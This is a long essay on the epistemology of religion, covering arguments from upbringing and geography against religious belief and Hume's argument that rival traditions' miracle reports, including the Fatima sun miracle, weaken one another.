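Long before anyone studied the psychology of religion, people noticed how closely religion follows upbringing. De Cruz quotes the Persian theologian al-Ghazali, who wrote in about 1100 that he had seen Christian children always grow up to be Christians, Jewish children Jews and Muslim children Muslims. He also recalled a saying of Muhammad that every child is born with a sound nature, and that the parents make the child a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian.

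These thoughts led al-Ghazali to doubt much more than religion. He noted that our senses can mislead us, since the sun looks smaller than a coin, and that we believe absurd things in dreams. He eventually thought he had found a firmer basis for his faith through the mystical practices of the Sufis, but those too were part of the Muslim world he had grown up in.

John Stuart Mill used a similar observation in *On Liberty* (1859) to criticise people who are certain that the opinions of their own society are right. He wrote that the same causes that make someone "a Churchman in London" would have made them "a Buddhist or a Confucian in Pekin".

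Recent philosophers have tried to say exactly what is wrong with a belief that depends on birthplace. De Cruz reports a version by the American philosopher Tomas Bogardus, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If you had grown up in another place or time and formed your religious beliefs in the same way, you could easily have believed what you now consider false.
2. So you did not form your religious beliefs safely.
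3. So they are not knowledge.

A belief is safe, in this sense, if the way the person formed it could not easily have led them to a false belief. De Cruz doubts that knowledge always requires safety, and uses an example from the philosopher Neil Levy. American liberals mostly accept that people are changing the climate, but many would have rejected this if they had grown up in conservative families. They still seem to know it, because the people they trust learned it from scientists.

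On this view, it doesn't matter that you were lucky in your teachers, provided that what they taught you goes back to a good source. Al-Ghazali thought that Muslims were lucky in just this way. But Christians think the same of themselves. Someone who doubts the climate scientists can compare their predictions with later temperatures, but it is much harder to find a test of a revelation that both Christians and Muslims would accept.

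Another version of the argument concerns arbitrariness. The philosopher Roger White compares upbringing to a pill that randomly gives you either a high or a low credence in some claim. If you learned that such a pill had given you your credence of 0.7, and could just as easily have given you 0.1, it would be hard to justify keeping it.

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, replies that a pill produces a single isolated belief, whereas religious belief has many causes and is connected to many of a person's other beliefs. Following philosophers such as Miriam Schoenfield, she thinks people can sometimes respond reasonably to the same evidence in different ways. But she accepts that some discoveries about a belief's origin should lower our confidence in it. Her example is a voter who believes that immigrants are swamping the country, then learns that a political campaign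 targeted her with false news stories because she seemed anxious.

The many connections between a religious belief and the rest of a person's outlook support that belief less than De Cruz suggests. If someone's whole outlook came from their upbringing, its coherence does not show that any part of it is true. People in rival religions also have coherent outlooks.

### Replies to the argument from birthplace

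The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. People also learn the multiplication tables because adults teach them. Explaining a religious belief by upbringing can therefore weaken the grounds for it but can't show that it is false. Still, children in Riyadh and Bangkok learn the same multiplication tables but different religions, and teaching that leads to contradictory beliefs in different places can't be reliable everywhere.

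A second reply is that the argument applies equally to unbelief. More than nine in ten people who grow up without a religion stay without one, and an atheist from Prague might have been a Muslim if she had grown up in Cairo. The argument applies to philosophers too. In De Cruz's survey of 139 philosophers of religion, 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing or education as a reason for their interest in the subject. One professor lost her faith during an introductory philosophy course, and might have kept it at a different university.

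So the argument gives no reason to prefer atheism to religion, though it may give both believers and atheists a reason to be less confident. De Cruz notes that agnostics can't avoid the argument by suspending judgment, since that attitude also depends on a person's background.

The most promising reply is that adults can reassess what they learned as children, as al-Ghazali did. But staying in a religion, like lasting belief in general, is not enough evidence by itself. About 99% of people raised Muslim are still Muslim as adults, and the same is true of people raised Hindu. The two religions contradict each other about rebirth and much else, so at least one religion with false distinctive doctrines keeps about 99% of its people. A true religion could keep at most 100%, so if other false religions kept people equally well, a person's staying would favor the religion's truth by a likelihood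 ratio of at most about 1.01.

People who stay in their religion after seriously studying others give better evidence, but surveys of religious identity do not separate them from people who have never considered leaving. Leaving Islam is also a crime in some countries.

### Whether geography is evidence against God

The argument from birthplace concerns how confident an individual should be. Maitzen (2006), in *Divine hiddenness and the demographics of theism*, argues that the geography of belief is also evidence that God does not exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

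1. A perfectly loving God would want a relationship with everyone, and people can't have a relationship with someone they do not believe exists.
2. Belief in God is very uneven. At least 95% of people in Saudi Arabia are Muslims, whereas 95% of people in Thailand are Buddhists, so at most about 5% of Thais believe in God.
3. Culture and politics can easily explain this unevenness, but God's purposes can't.
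4. So the unevenness is evidence for naturalism over theism.

Maitzen supports premise 3 by examining theists' usual explanations for unbelief. Some say that unbelievers are sinful or stubborn. Others say that God stays hidden so that people can choose freor seek him humbly. Maitzen replies that people are presumably about as stubborn, free and humble in Thailand as in Saudi Arabia. Such traits vary among individuals but, like deafness, are not concentrated in particular countries. Sin may be an inadequate explanation in any case, since Baker-Hytch (2023) concludes in *On sin-based responses to divine hiddenness* that a sufficient explanation of unbelief needs other causes as well.

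Premise 2 treats affiliation as belief, and some Thai Buddhists may believe in a supreme god. So the true gap is probably smaller than 95% to 5%, but it would have to be far smaller to remove the problem. More importantly, the argument applies only to a loving God who wants people to know him, not to every kind of High God.

Maitzen also uses geography against Calvin's claim about an inborn awareness of God. Belief in God is spread unevenly across humanity, unlike inborn abilities such as hearing or the ability to learn a language. A defender could reply that the ability to learn a language leads to Arabic in one country and Thai in another. But if the inborn awareness leads as easily to Buddhism as to Islam, it is not an awareness of God in particular.

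#### Marsh's reply

In *Do the demographics of theistic belief disconfirm theism?*, Marsh (2008) answers Maitzen by appealing to Molinism, the view that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. A Molinist can suppose that God knew who would not respond to him in this life even if they believed, and arranged for many of them to be born where belief is rare. The uneven distribution of belief would then be part of a plan, and God could still offer these people a relationship after death.

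The Molinist account is possible, but hardly anyone would have predicted it before seeing a map of the world's religions. It also fits badly with how that map has changed. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 1% of the world's Christians in the early 1900s and 31% in 2020. If the account is right, God began placing many more receptive people there at about the time missionaries and colonial governments arrived. Culture and politics explain the change without that coincidence.

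Marsh later became more sympathetic to arguments of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* cites his later argument that naturalism explains "natural nonbelief" better than theism does. He had in mind early humans who, he thought, had no idea of a High God. Braddock replies that the evidence about prehistoric beliefs is too weak to show this.

#### Baker-Hytch's reply

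The philosopher Max Baker-Hytch published a different reply in 2016, which Blanton (2023) sets out in detail in *Divine hiddenness, the demographics of theism, and mutual epistemic dependence*. Baker-Hytch argues that God would have good reason to create people who depend on one another for most of their knowledge, because such people can trust one another, share responsibility for what others know, and develop intellectual virtues such as care and honesty. They will also tend to believe what their neighbours believe, especially about matters that are hard to check. So belief in God will be common in some places and rare in others, as it is.

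Baker-Hytch adds that people who do not believe in God may still have a limited relationship with him. He imagines an atheist, Anders, who lives a good life and is deeply grateful to be alive. God might accept this gratitude as if Anders had directed it to him, and Anders might one day recognise whom he had been thanking. Blanton objects that a loving parent would not usually want a child to know them only through anonymous letters.

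Blanton's main objection is that God could have let people depend on one another for nearly everything except belief in God. Almost everyone in every country believes, without being taught, that other people have minds. God could have made his existence equally obvious, or given everyone a quiet sense of his presence that they were free to ignore. People would still have had plenty of other things to teach one another.

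A theist could follow the British philosopher Richard Swinburne and answer that leaving some people without belief gives believers the valuable responsibility of telling them about God. Blanton replies that believers could still pass on other religious knowledge, and that this responsibility is not worth leaving millions of people without a relationship with God.

Baker-Hytch explains why unbelief would cluster by country if God left people to learn about him from one another, but not why a loving God would do that. A theist who has another good explanation for why God allows unbelief can therefore accept its uneven distribution without much further difficulty, but Baker-Hytch doesn't supply that explanation for a theist who lacks one.

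Anyone who treats the number of believers as evidence for God should also consider how unevenly belief is spread across the world. Suppose widespread belief has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of God, as in the example above, and its unevenness is half as probable if God exists as if he does not. The combined ratio is 0.625, which lowers a credence of 0.1 to about 0.06. If Baker-Hytch is right and the unevenness is nearly as probable if God exists as if he does not, with a ratio of 0.9, the combined ratio is about 1.1 and the credence rises to 0.11.

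## How religious traditions respond to one another's miracle reports

If upbringing explains why most people have the religion they do, believers who want to show that theirs is true need evidence other than how many people share it. Many have pointed to miracles. A voice from heaven could be evidence for a religion even if hardly anyone belonged to it. But nearly every large tradition has miracle reports, and its followers have had to decide how to interpret the reports of other traditions.

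*Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* notes that members of a denomination must believe some miracle stories and reject others, and may decide for themselves about the rest. For example, Catholics must believe that Jesus rose from the dead but may doubt that Saint Denis walked for miles carrying his own severed head.

### Four responses

People who reject a rival tradition's doctrines have four main ways to deal with its miracles.

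One response is to deny that the event happened. In Matthew 28:11–15, the chief priests pay the soldiers who guarded Jesus's tomb to say that his disciples stole the body during the night. Matthew adds that Jews were still telling this story in his day. He is hostile to the story, but his account shows that some people who heard about the resurrection had an ordinary explanation for the empty tomb.

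*It happened through magic or demons.* In Mark 3:22, scribes from Jerusalem accept that Jesus drives out demons but say that he does it with the help of Beelzebul, the prince of demons. Jesus replies that Satan would hardly fight his own side. The Greek philosopher Celsus, writing in the 170s, claimed that Jesus had learned magic in Egypt. He compared Jesus to the sorcerers who drove out demons in marketplaces for a few coins, and asked whether we must think that they are sons of God too. We know this from the Christian theologian Origen, who quoted Celsus at length to refute him. Origen answered that sorcerers don't use their tricks to make spectators better people, as Jesus did. Yet he treated Asclepius, the Greek god of healing, much as Celsus had treated Jesus. He wrote that even if a demon of that name did cure the sick, this would not show that the demon was good, because bad people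 can have the power to heal too.

A religious tradition can accept that a rival's miracle happened but deny that it supports the rival's doctrine. In Deuteronomy 13:1–3, Moses considers a prophet who announces a sign that comes true and uses it to urge the Israelites to worship other gods. Moses does not suggest that the sign is fake, but he says they must not listen, because God is testing them.

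Followers of one religion sometimes accept another's miracle reports but interpret them differently. According to the Qur'an (3:49 and 5:110), Jesus healed the blind and lepers, raised the dead, and brought a clay bird to life, all with God's permission. Muslims therefore accept much of the evidence that Christians cite for the divinity of Jesus, but conclude that he was a prophet, not God, because he needed God's permission. Similarly, Rockwood (2022) explains in *Locke and Hume on competing miracles* that the miracles of Moses are evidence for Judaism but not against Christianity, because Christians also accept Moses.

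Each response raises a problem for the believer who gives it. Someone who says that a rival's witnesses lied or were mistaken has to explain why their own witnesses did not lie or make mistakes. Someone who blames demons concedes that something supernatural happened, which may help in an argument with a naturalist. But if demons can work wonders, the believer also needs a way to show that demons were not behind their own religion's miracles. The response in Deuteronomy raises a similar problem because it implies that a real sign can accompany a false doctrine.

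Accepting another religion's miracle is the easiest response, but it works only if the event can be separated from the doctrine. Rockwood reports an example from the philosopher Travis Dumsday, in which a Hindu mother prays to the god Ganesha to cure her dying child. A Christian can accept the child's recovery as a miracle and believe that the Christian God performed it out of kindness. A Muslim would find it much harder to accept the resurrection of Jesus, because on the usual reading of the Qur'an he did not die on the cross.

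### Buddhist and Daoist miracles

The same problem comes up in religions not centred on a single God. In an early Buddhist scripture, the *Kevatta Sutta*, a follower urges the Buddha to have a monk perform wonders to win converts. The Buddha admits that such powers exist but refuses. He says that if a monk flew through the air, a sceptic would attribute it to a magic charm. He prefers what he calls the miracle of instruction, meaning teaching that changes how people live.

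Later Buddhists told many miracle stories anyway. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* mentions stories about the Buddha's past lives, holy monks and nuns, and the bodhisattva Guanyin. Around 900, Chinese Daoists replied with their own stories, in which the miracles came from temple gods, statues and icons, and deified teachers such as Laozi.

John Locke thought that miracles in religions with many gods did not threaten Christianity, because a god who is one among many has no reason to use miracles to abolish the worship of the others. This is partly right, since a Chinese family could pray to both Guanyin and Laozi, and a miracle by one would not count against the other. But Daoists also told miracle stories in reply to Buddhist ones, so people whose gods could coexist still used miracles to compete.

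### The Protestant doctrine that miracles had ceased

By the late sixteenth century, Protestants in England widely believed that miracles had ended at some point between the events in the Book of Acts and about AD 600. They argued that God had used miracles to give scripture its authority, and that people no longer needed miracles once they had scripture. This allowed Protestants to believe every miracle in the Bible, and perhaps a few from the early church, while rejecting nearly all the later ones that Catholics reported. They also argued that priests had an obvious motive for inventing miracles, since pilgrims brought money to shrines.

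During the civil wars and the republic of the mid-seventeenth century, some English Protestants began to report miracles themselves. Baptists claimed to heal the sick, and George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, wrote a book of their miracles. Such groups also used miracles and prophecies to claim political authority. After the monarchy returned in 1660, respectable clergymen were surer than ever that the age of miracles was over.

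The date of 600 does not fit the reason they gave for it. If miracles were meant to establish the authority of scripture, they could have stopped several centuries earlier, when the last book of the Bible was finished. If they were meant to help spread the religion among people who had never heard of it, missionaries to Japan in the sixteenth century needed them as much as the apostles had. But a cut-off at 600 suits people who respected the early church and thought the medieval popes had corrupted it.

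The most awkward case for British Protestants came from Paris. After François de Pâris died in 1727, sick people reported cures at his tomb in the cemetery of Saint-Médard. Pâris was a Jansenist, part of a strict Catholic movement whose teachings the popes had condemned. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* describes the evidence, which included 120 witnesses to a single healing and statements from 22 priests. David Hume, who used the case to argue against miracles in general, thought this evidence much stronger than the evidence for the Bible's miracles.

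Hume's critics tried to show that biblical miracles were different from other reported miracles. The table lists four of their criteria, each with a biblical passage that raises a difficulty for it.

| Criterion | Why it seems to exclude Catholic miracles | A difficulty from the Bible |
|---|---|---|
| Did the miracle help to establish a religion? (George Campbell) | Most took place among people who were already Catholics | Elisha made an iron axe head float to help a fellow believer |
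| Did the witnesses stand to gain? (William Adams, John Leland) | Shrines and relics made money | Jesus's followers wanted other people to believe in him |
| Did religious fervour carry the witnesses away? (Adams) | People at Pâris's tomb fell into convulsions | Onlookers at Pentecost thought that the apostles were drunk |
| Did the miracles stop when somebody interfered? (George Lyttelton) | The cures ended when the authorities walled off the tomb | Jesus could do few miracles in Nazareth, where people did not believe in him |

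These are sensible questions. Campbell's criterion, for example, reflects how quick people are to believe a story that supports what they already think. But the critics applied it unevenly. The Jansenists had powerful enemies in their own church and government, so their miracle reports did not have an easy audience. In 1656, a Jansenist girl recovered from a serious eye infection after touching a thorn said to come from Jesus's crown, and an investigator sent by the French court came away convinced, despite being hostile to the movement. The criterion also favours Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, whose followers reported healings while establishing a new religion.

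A Protestant could reply that the apostles risked their lives for what they said, which is a good reason to think they were sincere. But some Jansenists went to prison, and sincere people can be mistaken.

Another clergyman, Thomas Rutherforth, saw the danger in all such general rules. He warned that Protestants who tried to refute every Catholic miracle at once might "unsettle the foundations of christianity itself", and recommended examining the best-attested ones individually. This is fairer but an enormous task, and some of the Catholic miracles may turn out to be better supported than some of the biblical ones.

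Locke suggested comparing the miracles themselves. He thought God would make sure that the greatest displays of power supported the true religion, as when Moses outdid Pharaoh's magicians. But we have to establish that the miracles happened before we can compare them, and more spectacular events usually need stronger evidence.

### Pascal's circle

It may seem simplest to judge a miracle by the doctrine it supports, as Moses does in Deuteronomy. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal, who was the uncle of the girl with the eye infection, saw a problem with this. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* quotes his remark that "if doctrine governs miracles, then miracles are useless for doctrine". His reasoning can be set out as follows:

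1. Suppose we accept that a miracle comes from God only if the doctrine it supports is true.
2. Then we have to know whether the doctrine is true before we can accept the miracle.
3. So the miracle can't be how we find out that the doctrine is true.

Pascal proposed checking first whether the people reporting the miracle had broken away from the church. If they had, their error was already plain and the miracle could be ignored. If they had not, and the doctrine was in dispute, the miracle should decide the matter. Protestants could not use this rule because they had broken away from Rome themselves. It also would not help settle a dispute between Catholics and Orthodox Christians, who disagree about which of them left the other.

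Judging miracles by doctrine can also have unwelcome results for the person doing it. Someone who thinks the doctrine of hell is wicked might have to reject the miracles of Jesus, who taught it.

Bayes' rule partly avoids this circular reasoning, because a doctrine's plausibility can affect our conclusion without deciding it in advance. Someone who thinks a doctrine is almost certainly false is right to be more suspicious of a miracle report that supports it, but can still count the report as some evidence for the doctrine.

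Anyone who lets doctrine overrule miracle reports faces a problem of circularity. If no sign, however impressive, could count in favour of another god, then signs don't decide between gods. An Israelite could answer that the escape from Egypt had already settled which god to worship. But that answer also relies on miracles, and followers of another god might make the same claim about their own god's miracles.

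### Judging miracles by the number of witnesses

A standard based on numbers has the attraction that it does not mention doctrine at all. The best-known Jewish version comes from Judah Halevi, a poet and philosopher from Spain. In his *Kuzari*, which he finished in about 1140, a pagan king questions a philosopher, a Christian and a Muslim before turning to a rabbi. The rabbi appeals to what a whole people saw and heard when God gave them the law at Mount Sinai. Later defenders have developed this into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

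1. Jews have a tradition that God spoke at Sinai in front of their entire nation, including 600,000 men.
2. A single prophet can invent a private revelation, but nobody could convince a nation that its own ancestors had all witnessed such an event if their parents had never mentioned it.
3. So nobody invented the story later.
4. So the event happened.

The argument does point to a real difference between religions. Muhammad received his revelations alone, and the risen Jesus appeared only to his followers and a few others. Christians and Muslims also accept that God gave Moses the law, but they learned this from Jewish tradition, so their agreement adds little independent support.

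The main objection is that we have one tradition claiming that 600,000 men were there, not 600,000 separate reports. Likewise, a letter saying that a thousand people saw a ghost is only one report.

Premise 2 is also doubtful, because a nation can come to believe a story gradually if each generation makes a smaller event slightly grander. The Bible itself describes breaks in the tradition. In Judges 2:10, a generation grows up not knowing what God had done for Israel, and in 2 Kings 22, a priest finds a forgotten book of the law in the Temple.

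Muslim scholars have a stricter standard. They call a report *mutawatir*, or mass-transmitted, if so many people passed it on at every stage, beginning with the eyewitnesses, that they could not have agreed on a lie or all made the same mistake. Requiring many transmitters at every stage deals with the objection to Halevi, because a large crowd described in a story does not count unless many of its members passed the story on.

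In the Qur'an, Muhammad does not claim to work miracles like those of Jesus, and many Muslims regard the book itself as his one great miracle. But stories of other miracles spread, and in the ninth century the convert 'Ali al-Tabari compiled a list of them. Few of these stories are individually mass-transmitted. Muslim scholars argued that together they still establish that Muhammad worked miracles, just as many separate anecdotes about the generosity of Hatim, a famous Arab poet, establish that he was generous. The argument is reasonable if the anecdotes are independent, but Catholics could also make it about their saints, and Buddhists about Guanyin.

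The crucifixion is the hardest case for the standard. Christians and Jews both passed on the report that Jesus died on a cross, and they had opposite reasons to care about it. Muslim theologians commonly replied that the report went back to only a few people. Others held that the witnesses saw a man whom God had made to look like Jesus. The commentator Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, who died in 1210, recognised that this second reply undermines the standard, because if God deceives crowds, no number of eyewitnesses is enough. The first reply avoids this problem, but it depends on knowing how many people first passed on a report, which later generations usually can't check.

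Scholars also disagreed about how many people must report something for it to be certain. Al-Ghazali held that there is no fixed number, and that we know there were enough when we find ourselves certain. That may describe how people come to trust reports, but it can't settle a dispute between two religions when members of both are certain.

Even when a report passes the test, it may not establish the doctrine. The mass transmission of the Qur'an is good evidence that Muhammad recited it, but does not show whether the words came from God.

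### The sun miracle at Fatima

In 1917 three shepherd children near Fatima, in Portugal, said that the Virgin Mary had promised a miracle on 13 October. New Histories' *The Portuguese Miracle of the Sun* puts the crowd that day at 30,000 to 100,000. At least a hundred accounts from witnesses survive. Most describe the sun turning pale enough to look at, spinning and changing colour, and some add that it seemed to fall towards the earth. Only two or three people reported seeing nothing.

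In the autumn of 2025, bloggers debated the reported miracle at Fatima at length. According to *Things I Learned from the Fatima Discourse™*, the debate began when Ethan Muse, a Catholic, argued that the miracle was genuine and Evan Harkness-Murphy, a sceptic, argued that it was not. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, then published an investigation of about 30,000 words. *A Clash of Titans* introduces a debate between Muse and another Christian, Dustin Crummett, an Anglican who considers Catholicism provably false.

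Much of the debate about Fatima was about whether anything similar had happened elsewhere. Alexander found other crowds that had reported a spinning sun, but nearly all were at Catholic sites, and a Catholic could accept those as further miracles. Reports from other religions are a better test. Alexander considers one from Iran in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*. In November 1978 a rumour spread that the faithful would see Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the next full moon, and millions of people reportedly did. Even a communist journal endorsed the sighting. Alexander could not take it seriously, but asked himself why he treated it differently from Fatima. One answer is that the moon always has dark patches in which people can imagine a face, whereas the sun does not usually seem to spin.

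Readers also told Alexander about fire kasina, a Buddhist practice of meditating on a flame and then on its afterimage. Experienced meditators describe coloured discs that spin and move, which is strikingly similar to what people reported at Fatima. But the stronger effects usually take days or weeks of practice, and the crowd at Fatima had minutes at most. At that point Alexander said he was still about 60% as confused as when he started.

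In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* reported a much closer parallel from September 1998, when a crowd of about 20,000 gathered at the Dhammakaya temple near Bangkok. Someone called out that the sect's founder had appeared in the sky. Witnesses described a sun they could look at comfortably, which turned and changed from pink to blue to gold. *Most Serene of Sects Creates Uproar in Buddhism* (Mydans, 1999), a New York Times report, describes a similar event there on 5 October. One witness said that some people saw only a halo, while others saw the sun spinning in rainbow colours.

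The two cases differ. No one in Thailand seems to have predicted the event months ahead, and Alexander's sources do not mention the sun falling or wet clothes suddenly drying, which some people reported at Fatima. Many of the Thai witnesses also saw the founder with the sun at the centre of his body, which resembles an image that sect members are taught to visualise. But that practice does not explain why they saw the sun spin and change colour in nearly the same way as witnesses in Portugal did.

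Alexander later visited Medjugorje, a pilgrimage site in Bosnia where people still report sun miracles. In Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle*, he says his wife saw the evening sun become a pale disc that pulsed and changed colour for about thirty seconds, while to him it looked almost normal. A week or two after they got home to California, the same effect appeared under similar clouds. He attributes the effect to thin cloud, which can dim the sun enough to stare at but leave it bright enough to produce strong afterimages, and to small eye movements, which spread those afterimages into a shifting halo.

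Muse and other believers objected that the sun at Fatima was high and seemed unobscured, that nobody there complained of sore eyes, and that people miles away saw the miracle too. Alexander suggests that moist air after the rain dimmed the sun, and that the distant witnesses were looking up because they had heard the prediction. He admits that he cannot explain the spinning well, and he attributes the dried clothes to faulty memory. His explanation is therefore incomplete, but the sighting in California still supports it, because it happened without a crowd or a shrine, though the couple were looking out for it.

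Parallels like these can weaken the evidence for Catholicism even if nobody has fully explained them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives reports like those from Fatima a probability of 0.2 if Catholicism is true and 0.01 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a credence in Catholicism of 0.1 to 0.69. If they conclude from the Thai case that such reports have a probability of 0.1 even if Catholicism is false, the ratio falls to 2 and their credence should rise only to 0.18.

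Religious readers who thought that something supernatural had happened gave the traditional responses. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the devil had imitated a miracle at Fatima. Triablogue's *Problems With Roman Catholic Apparitions Of Mary* (2026) similarly attributes the visions of Mary at a Coptic church in Zeitoun, Egypt, to "a source of a lower nature". An Orthodox Christian told Alexander that Fatima could raise people's credence in the supernatural more than their credence in Catholicism. When the Thai case came to light, a reader suggested that the Catholic God had performed that miracle too, for the benefit of pagans. Another reader pointed out that Buddhists could say the same about Fatima.

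## Hume's argument that rival miracles weaken one another

If a Buddhist crowd and a Catholic crowd both report a spinning sun, neither report seems much help in choosing between Buddhism and Catholicism. David Hume argued more generally, in "Of Miracles", Section 10 of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), that the miracle stories of different religions count against one another.

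### Hume's maxim about testimony

Hume began with the general maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle, religious or not, unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone says they saw a dead man come back to life, we should consider whether it is more likely that this happened or that the person is lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely possibility. Hume thought the miracle would almost always be less likely, because people often lie or make mistakes, while in his view nobody has ever observed a dead person come back to life.

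In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican (2013) uses a medical test to illustrate what is right about the maxim. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and the test for it is correct 99.9% of the time. If a billion people took the test, 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition would test positive, but so would 999,999 of those who don't. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people guess a far higher figure because they forget how rare the condition is.

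The maxim fails in other cases. In 1967 the BBC announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Suppose the BBC got 5% of its racing reports wrong. Such a result was then much less likely beforehand than a mistaken report. Listeners were still right to believe the announcement, because a mistaken announcer could have said many other false things and would very rarely have told that particular story.

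Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, therefore revises the maxim. The question should be how likely someone would be to report that particular event if it hadn't happened. Answering it requires some psychology. False reports of a resurrection are much more likely than false reports about Foinavon, because people love marvels and believers want to promote their religion.

Philosophers also disagree about how much Hume claimed. Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, compares two of Hume's imaginary cases. Hume would believe historians if they all agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in 1600, but not if they all agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died that year and returned a month later to rule for three more years. Rockwood concludes that Hume thought no testimony could ever establish a real miracle, while Millican thinks Hume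 left that possibility open.

Both philosophers see a weakness in Hume's appeal to the laws of nature. Christians agree that the dead normally stay dead but believe God made an exception for Jesus. Millions of ordinary deaths are poor evidence against such an exception. Millican finds the other half of the essay stronger. In that half, Hume discusses psychology and the poor record of past miracle reports, and makes the argument about rival religions.

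### The contrary miracles argument

The argument, which philosophers call the contrary miracles argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Different religions contradict one another, so the religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China can't all be true.
2. Each of them has many miracle stories, and the purpose of each miracle is to show that its own religion is true.
3. So evidence for one religion's miracles is also evidence against every other religion.
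4. Evidence against a religion is evidence against the miracles that support it.
5. So evidence for the miracles of one religion counts against the miracles of all the others.

Hume used Turkey to stand for Islam and Siam (now Thailand) for Buddhism. He compared the situation to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

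The argument was not new. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, mentions versions that Thomas Chubb and Peter Annet had published earlier in the 1740s.

### Whether rival religions compete

Hume defended premise 1 by claiming that in religion "whatever is different is contrary". That is too strong, because if a priest of Athena worked a miracle, stories about Apollo would become more believable, since the same people worshipped both. *Hume, Contrary Miracles, and Religion as We Find It* accepts this objection but answers that Hume was describing how religions work in practice. His argument applies wherever the followers of one religion reject another's miracle stories. Christians and Muslims disagree in this way about the resurrection, so the premise holds for the two largest religions, though not for all.

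Premise 2 also has exceptions. Hume wrote in a letter that he had never read of a miracle "that was not meant to establish some new point of religion". But his own essay includes the Roman historian Tacitus's story that the emperor Vespasian cured a blind man with his spittle. Tacitus took the cure as a sign that the gods favoured Vespasian, not as proof of a doctrine.

Travis Dumsday's example of the Hindu mother shows that even a miracle that follows a prayer may not support the religion of the person who prayed. Rockwood adds that her child's recovery could make a religious view of the world more probable without making Hinduism probable. He thinks the same is true of the story that the Buddha levitated while meditating.

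People can also accept the same miracle and draw opposite conclusions from it. François Annat, a Jesuit opponent of the Jansenists, agreed that God had cured Pascal's niece with the holy thorn, but argued that God was making a last effort to convert the Jansenists. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, believed the witnesses to the cures at François de Pâris's tomb and attributed the cures to spirits fond of Catholicism.

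The philosopher A. E. Taylor objected that two strange events in different times and places can't contradict each other. A man could rise from the dead in Jerusalem and another could fly in India. Taylor is right, but his point doesn't help a believer who wants to use miracles as evidence. If the resurrection supports no doctrine, it isn't evidence against Islam or for Christianity.

### Whether evidence for one religion counts against another

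The American philosopher David Johnson used the example of a lottery with 1,000 tickets to attack the step to premise 3. Tickets 207 and 209 can't both win, but if we learn that the winning number is between 201 and 210, the chance that each of them wins rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The same evidence can therefore support two rival theories.

Rockwood replies that evidence does count against rival theories when it makes one theory more probable than not, as Christians think the resurrection does for Christianity. But evidence can make one theory probable and also raise the probability of a rival. Suppose someone who glimpsed the winning ticket says it was 209 or just possibly 207, and this raises the chance of 209 to 90% and of 207 to 10%. Ticket 207 is now a hundred times as likely to be the winner as it was before.

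A miracle counts against a rival religion only if the miracle is less likely when that religion is true than when it is false. The resurrection would count against Islam, since most Muslims deny that Jesus died on the cross. The recovery of a sick child after a Christian prayer may not, because a Muslim can believe that God is merciful to Christians. Such a recovery could raise the probability of both religions and lower that of naturalism.

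Earman also questions Hume's final step. Even if a miracle counts against a rival religion, it need not count against the rival's miracles. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in religion A, 0.1 in religion B, and 0.8 that neither is true. Each religion's best-known miracle has a probability of 0.5 if that religion is true, 0.05 if the other one is, and 0 if neither is, and the two miracles are otherwise unconnected. The probability that A's miracle happened is then 0.055.

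Suppose this person becomes certain that B's miracle happened. Their credence in religion A falls slightly, from 10% to 9%, but the probability they assign to A's miracle rises to 9.1%. Learning that miracles happen raises that probability more than the support for a rival religion lowers it.

The result is different for someone who was already sure that one of the two religions was true and thought them equally likely. For that person, learning of B's miracle lowers the probability of A's from 27.5% to 9.1%. So Hume's conclusion can hold for people who already believe in the supernatural and fail for people who doubt it.

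### Whether opposed evidence cancels out

Hume's comparison with a trial suggests that evidence for rival religions cancels out, which it sometimes does. Suppose two people watch a coin land, each is right nine times out of ten, and neither influences the other. One says heads and the other says tails. The first report favors heads by 9 to 1 and the second favors tails by 9 to 1, so the odds are even, as they were before either person spoke.

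But this depends on the witnesses being equally reliable. If the witness for tails is right only three times out of four, one testimony favors heads by 9 to 1 and the other favors tails by 3 to 1. Dividing 9 by 3 leaves odds of 3 to 1 for heads, so the weaker witness lowers our confidence in heads from 90% to 75%.

Hume said that we should keep the confidence that remains "after deducting the inferior" evidence. Subtraction gives the wrong answer, because taking 75% from 90% leaves 15%. Earman accepts that weighing one side against the other suits the contrary miracles argument, but he considers Hume's version crude. A judge who hears conflicting witnesses can often find good reasons to believe one side, and Hume gave no reason why we could not do the same with religions.

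The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel showed that opposed pieces of evidence can even combine to settle a question. Someone draws a marble from one of two urns, each equally likely:

| Urn | Marbles |
|---|---|
| A | One rough white, one smooth white, one smooth green |
| B | Two rough green, one smooth white |

If we learn only that the marble is white, there is a two-thirds chance that it came from urn A. If we learn only that it is rough, there is a two-thirds chance that it came from urn B. But if we learn that it is both white and rough, it must have come from urn A. (Rockwood's retelling mistakenly makes the deciding marble white and smooth.)

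Something similar could happen with religions. The healings of Jesus, taken alone, might favour Christianity over Islam, while the Qur'an, if it is a miracle, favours Islam. Together they might favour Islam, because Muslims traditionally accept both as miracles and Christians accept only the healings. A Christian would then want to add the evidence for the resurrection.

The coin example also leaves out the possibility that both sides are wrong, which matters in religion. The table shows what happens if someone hears a miracle report from each of two rival religions. Each report is eight times as probable if its religion is true as if it is false.

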